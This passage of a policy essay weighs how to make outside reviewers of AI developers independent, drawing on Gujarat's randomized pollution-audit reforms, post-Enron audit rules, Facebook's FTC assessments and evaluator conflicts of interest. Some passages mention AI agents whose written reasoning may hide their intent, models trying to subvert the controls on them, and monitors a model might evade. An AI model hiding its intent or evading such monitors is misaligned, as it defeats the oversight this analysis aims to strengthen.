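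On-site inspectors would help at an AI company, as they do at a nuclear plant, because they can look into problems that no indicator covers. The NRC had inspectors at Davis-Besse, however, so their presence is not enough. Someone also has to collect their observations, compare them with the company's figures and check whether the assumptions behind those figures still hold. At an AI developer, one such assumption is that agents' written reasoning will reveal what they intend to do. A reviewer should test this assumption regularly instead of waiting for an incident to disprove it.

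The Boeing panel's legal powers would also suit reviews of AI developers. Boeing has valuable trade secrets, yet Congress gave outsiders access to its unredacted records and staff, and the panel published 27 findings without disclosing proprietary information. Legislators could give AI reviewers the same access and set the same deadlines for publishing the report and answering its recommendations. But they should create a standing body instead of a temporary panel, because the Boeing panel disbanded when it submitted its report and could not check later whether employees had learned what the dashboard measured.

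## Whether reviewers can be independent and numerous enough

A standing body of AI reviewers would need people who can report bad news without being penalized for it, and enough of them to cover every large developer. The best evidence on reviewers' independence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a new way of hiring, paying and checking pollution auditors cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Finding enough reviewers may be harder, because many people with the skill to review a frontier developer work for one, have worked for one or need its permission to do their research.

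### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Originally, each plant chose and paid the firm that audited it. The state recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. It could also decertify an auditor for a false report. Even so, the regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that auditors skipped some of the measurements.

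In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, randomly moved 233 to a new system, and left 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to how closely auditors' readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

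The researchers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the researchers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5 percent in the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing better firms.

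Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28 percent and add that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

The experiment cannot show which reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody re-checked the readings, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor. Re-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. A legislature that copied only the central pool therefore could not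 count on the same result.

The package also needed a regulator that punished violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of almost 10 percent of the plants. An AI developer that faces no consequence for poor monitoring would have less reason to improve it after an honest review.

Some of an AI reviewer's work would be easier to re-check than a measurement of smoke from a chimney, because the logs stay the same while the smoke varies. A second team could draw its own sample from the same logs and recount the unmonitored sessions. Judgments about adequacy would be harder to re-check, because two honest reviewers might disagree about whether leaving 10 percent of sessions unmonitored is too risky. A bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will conclude.

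### Company auditors after Enron

American companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors under the act, but it banned auditors from selling them many other services and required audit firms to change the lead partner on each audit after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but the act did not require it.

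The board's inspectors still find many audits in which the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. These made up 34 percent of the audits inspected in 2021, 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The four largest firms did better, at 26 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024.

An auditor can do too little work on accurate accounts, so these figures do not mean that 39 percent of company accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Nobody knows what the rates would have been without the act, since the country has no comparison group like Gujarat's. Still, 20 years of licensing, inspections and partner rotation have not made audits reliably thorough, which the public would not know without the inspections.

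The inspections also gave audit firms a reason to find out in advance which audits would be checked. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the oversight board and used leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and other misconduct. An AI regulator that re-checks reviewers' work would need to keep secret which reviews it plans to check and restrict which jobs its staff can take when they leave.

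### Facebook's privacy assessments

The closest precedent for reviewing a technology company's internal controls is probably Facebook's 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The settlement required Facebook to have an outside professional assess its privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. In December 2015, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz app. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. The app had collected most of it before February 2015, but a reviewer who traced how Facebook handled the discovery should have had serious questions about the controls.

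In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and issued a new order, which requires the assessor to gather facts, sample and test independently, and not to rely primarily on what managers assert. The order also lets the FTC remove the assessor. One company's experience does not show how often such reviews fail, but the FTC evidently concluded that approving a reputable firm was not enough. The Illinois audit law requires auditors to disclose their methods but does not prohibit them from relying mainly on managers' statements.

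### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports. The students found reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent.

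The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that play a large enough part in a decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that has no tool from one that has decided its tool is exempt.

New York City relied largely on complaints to find violations, and received two in the first two years. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

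Frontier AI laws leave less room for this, because they define the companies they cover by computing power, revenue or spending, which officials can check. But a developer could still leave an internal tool out of a review by deciding that it does not count as an agent, which is another reason not to let developers set the scope.

### Who can review AI developers

A handful of small groups do most of the specialized work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among them, and notes that most evaluators are nonprofits. Accounting firms and defense contractors such as Booz Allen have far more staff and long experience checking clients' records, but less experience looking for deception by AI agents. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the developers. It supports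 the FRONTIER Act, arguing that a guaranteed market would draw engineers and auditors into independent work.

Reviewers need a wide range of skills. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs to mirror the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Some testing is also expensive. An evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that responsibly testing whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

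There seems to be no public estimate of how many reviewers a national mandate would need, but OpenAI's first embedded assessments, neither of which covers the whole company, allow a rough one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of full-time work. The team will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week project on how well the company's own tests capture behavior such as deception.

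If each developer needed four six-person teams all year, each with a different specialty, covering the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 144 people. At an assumed $400,000 per person for pay, security and equipment, that would cost about $58 million a year, or just under $10 million per company. The cost per company is somewhat more than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a high-assurance audit, but only 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion. Large developers could easily pay that, but it would be much harder to find 144 qualified people whom the public would consider independent.

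### Ties to developers and donors

Reviewers can depend on a developer without taking its money. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be careful so that developers will have them back. A group that studies frontier models needs access to them, and under a voluntary system the developer can stop inviting the group.

Reviewers and developers also hire from the same small group of people. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which designed the four assurance levels for frontier audits, launched under Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research and AGI readiness at OpenAI. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR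 replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

Much of the funding for AI evaluation comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious threat to humanity. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil industry inspector with similar backing.

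These ties could bias a review in either direction, since a donor with shares in a developer might prefer a favorable report and one who fears a catastrophe might prefer an alarming one. Bak-Coleman documents the connections but does not show that they changed a finding, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence and of OpenAI's models. But he is right that public trust depends partly on appearances. He cites METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

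### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September 2026, evaluators and researchers published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Jefferson Public Radio later reported more than 200 signatories. Several signatories run organizations that would get work from external reviews.

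The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They say no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make the evaluator's pay depend on its findings. They also want companies to admit several organizations with different expertise, give them the same access as senior risk staff, and let them speak directly to the board. The letter still allows a developer to pay its evaluator a flat fee, and having the reviewed company pay its reviewer worked badly in Gujarat. The signatories do, however, ask for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

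The forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its checklist has large gaps. The employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it would miss someone who left last month or is negotiating a job. Citing METR's own disclosures, he alleges that one evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR evidently did not hide this, but the answer to the employment question was still "No".

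He also points to Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI admitted in November. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not stop it from assessing OpenAI. A rival's stake could make a reviewer too harsh, or make OpenAI reluctant to show the reviewer anything valuable.

### How strict the rules can be

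According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. A rule that excluded everyone from those laboratories could leave reviews to people who do not know where to look for problems.

The number of qualified people a conflict-of-interest rule excludes depends on its details. Suppose 100 people are qualified to review, and 60 of them recently worked for one of six developers, ten at each. Excluding everyone with a recent tie to any developer leaves 40 reviewers, while barring people only from reviewing their own former employer leaves 90 for each developer. The second rule would let a former Anthropic employee who still owns Anthropic shares review OpenAI, so it would also need to require reviewers to sell their shares in every developer.

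Medicine has dealt with the same shortage. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. When two American heart associations write treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to a company that sells a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on related recommendations. Similarly, in an AI review, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how the logs work and suggest which ones to check, and colleagues without such ties could decide what the report concludes.

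The work can also be divided by difficulty. Data engineers and auditors from other industries could learn to count sessions, trace alerts and compare a dashboard with its source records. Fewer people know enough to judge whether a monitor would catch a model that is trying to evade it. A mandate could therefore require the simpler checks first and add these judgments as the number of specialists grows.

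### Comparing the remedies

Legislators have seven main ways to make reviewers more independent. The evidence for them is uneven, and most of it comes from outside AI.

| Remedy | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Government assigns the reviewer | Gujarat, as part of a package | Strong for the package, unknown alone |
| Pool funded by a levy | Gujarat's central pool; research on bond ratings | Strong for the package, suggestive alone |
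| Rotation | Gujarat's three-year limit and American partner rotation, neither of which prevented poor audits | Weak |
| Licensing | Certification failed in Gujarat without re-checks | Weak alone |
| Liability | American auditors can face lawsuits, yet inspectors still find many weak audits | Weak |
| Government inspectors | Gujarat's independent re-checks; inspections of American auditors; nuclear inspectors | Good for checking reviewers, mixed for replacing them |
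| Protection for reviewers who report bad news | Evaluators' own accounts | Plausible but untested |

Assigning reviewers to developers would work less well in AI than in Gujarat, where at least 34 audit firms took part each year. If only four groups were qualified to review a developer's monitoring, each would return about every fourth year, and its staff could still hope for a job with the developer. Assignment therefore needs a ban on reviewers taking such jobs for a year or two after a review. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods, but a statute could make them uniform.

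A levy would remove the developer's control over the fee. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that paying evaluators directly could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool the money, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The statute should set the levy by a formula, because developers could otherwise lobby to cut it after a bad year.

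Rotating reviewers too often could do harm. A team that needs four months to learn a company's systems would spend a third of a one-year term doing so. But reviewers who stay too long can grow friendly with staff, and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that embedding them is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A nonrenewable term of perhaps three years would give reviewers time to learn the systems and no reason to please the developer to get another contract.

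Officials can remove bad reviewers through licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act, or registration, as in California, but they first have to identify them, which requires re-checks like those in Gujarat. The planned federal report on the market for reviewers could show whether there are enough reviewers for officials to risk revoking a license.

Liability works poorly for small nonprofit reviewers, which could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster. The FRONTIER Act goes too far the other way by shielding licensed reviewers from most liability claims. A middle option would be to fine reviewers for knowingly or recklessly false findings, in proportion to their income.

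Government inspectors do not depend on developers for fees, but their inspections can also fall short. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because people thought government inspections had failed. The regulator there was responsible for about 20,000 plants, far more than the handful of AI developers that inspectors would have to cover. The government would need the fewest inspectors if they re-checked private reviewers' work instead of replacing the reviewers. If reviewers read 3,000 sessions at each of six developers, re-reading a fifth of them at five minutes each would take 300 hours, less than two months' work for one person.

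No trial has tested protections for reviewers, but the need is clear. METR has admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations affected how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack. Employees who talk to reviewers may need protection as well. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, and two of them told CNBC they believed it was for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two who spoke to CNBC said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

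Financial regulation offers a model for part of this protection. When an American public company dismisses its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor about its accounts. The auditor then files a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's statements. An AI law could require the same announcement, with a copy to the legislature, whenever a developer ends a review early or cuts off a reviewer's access.
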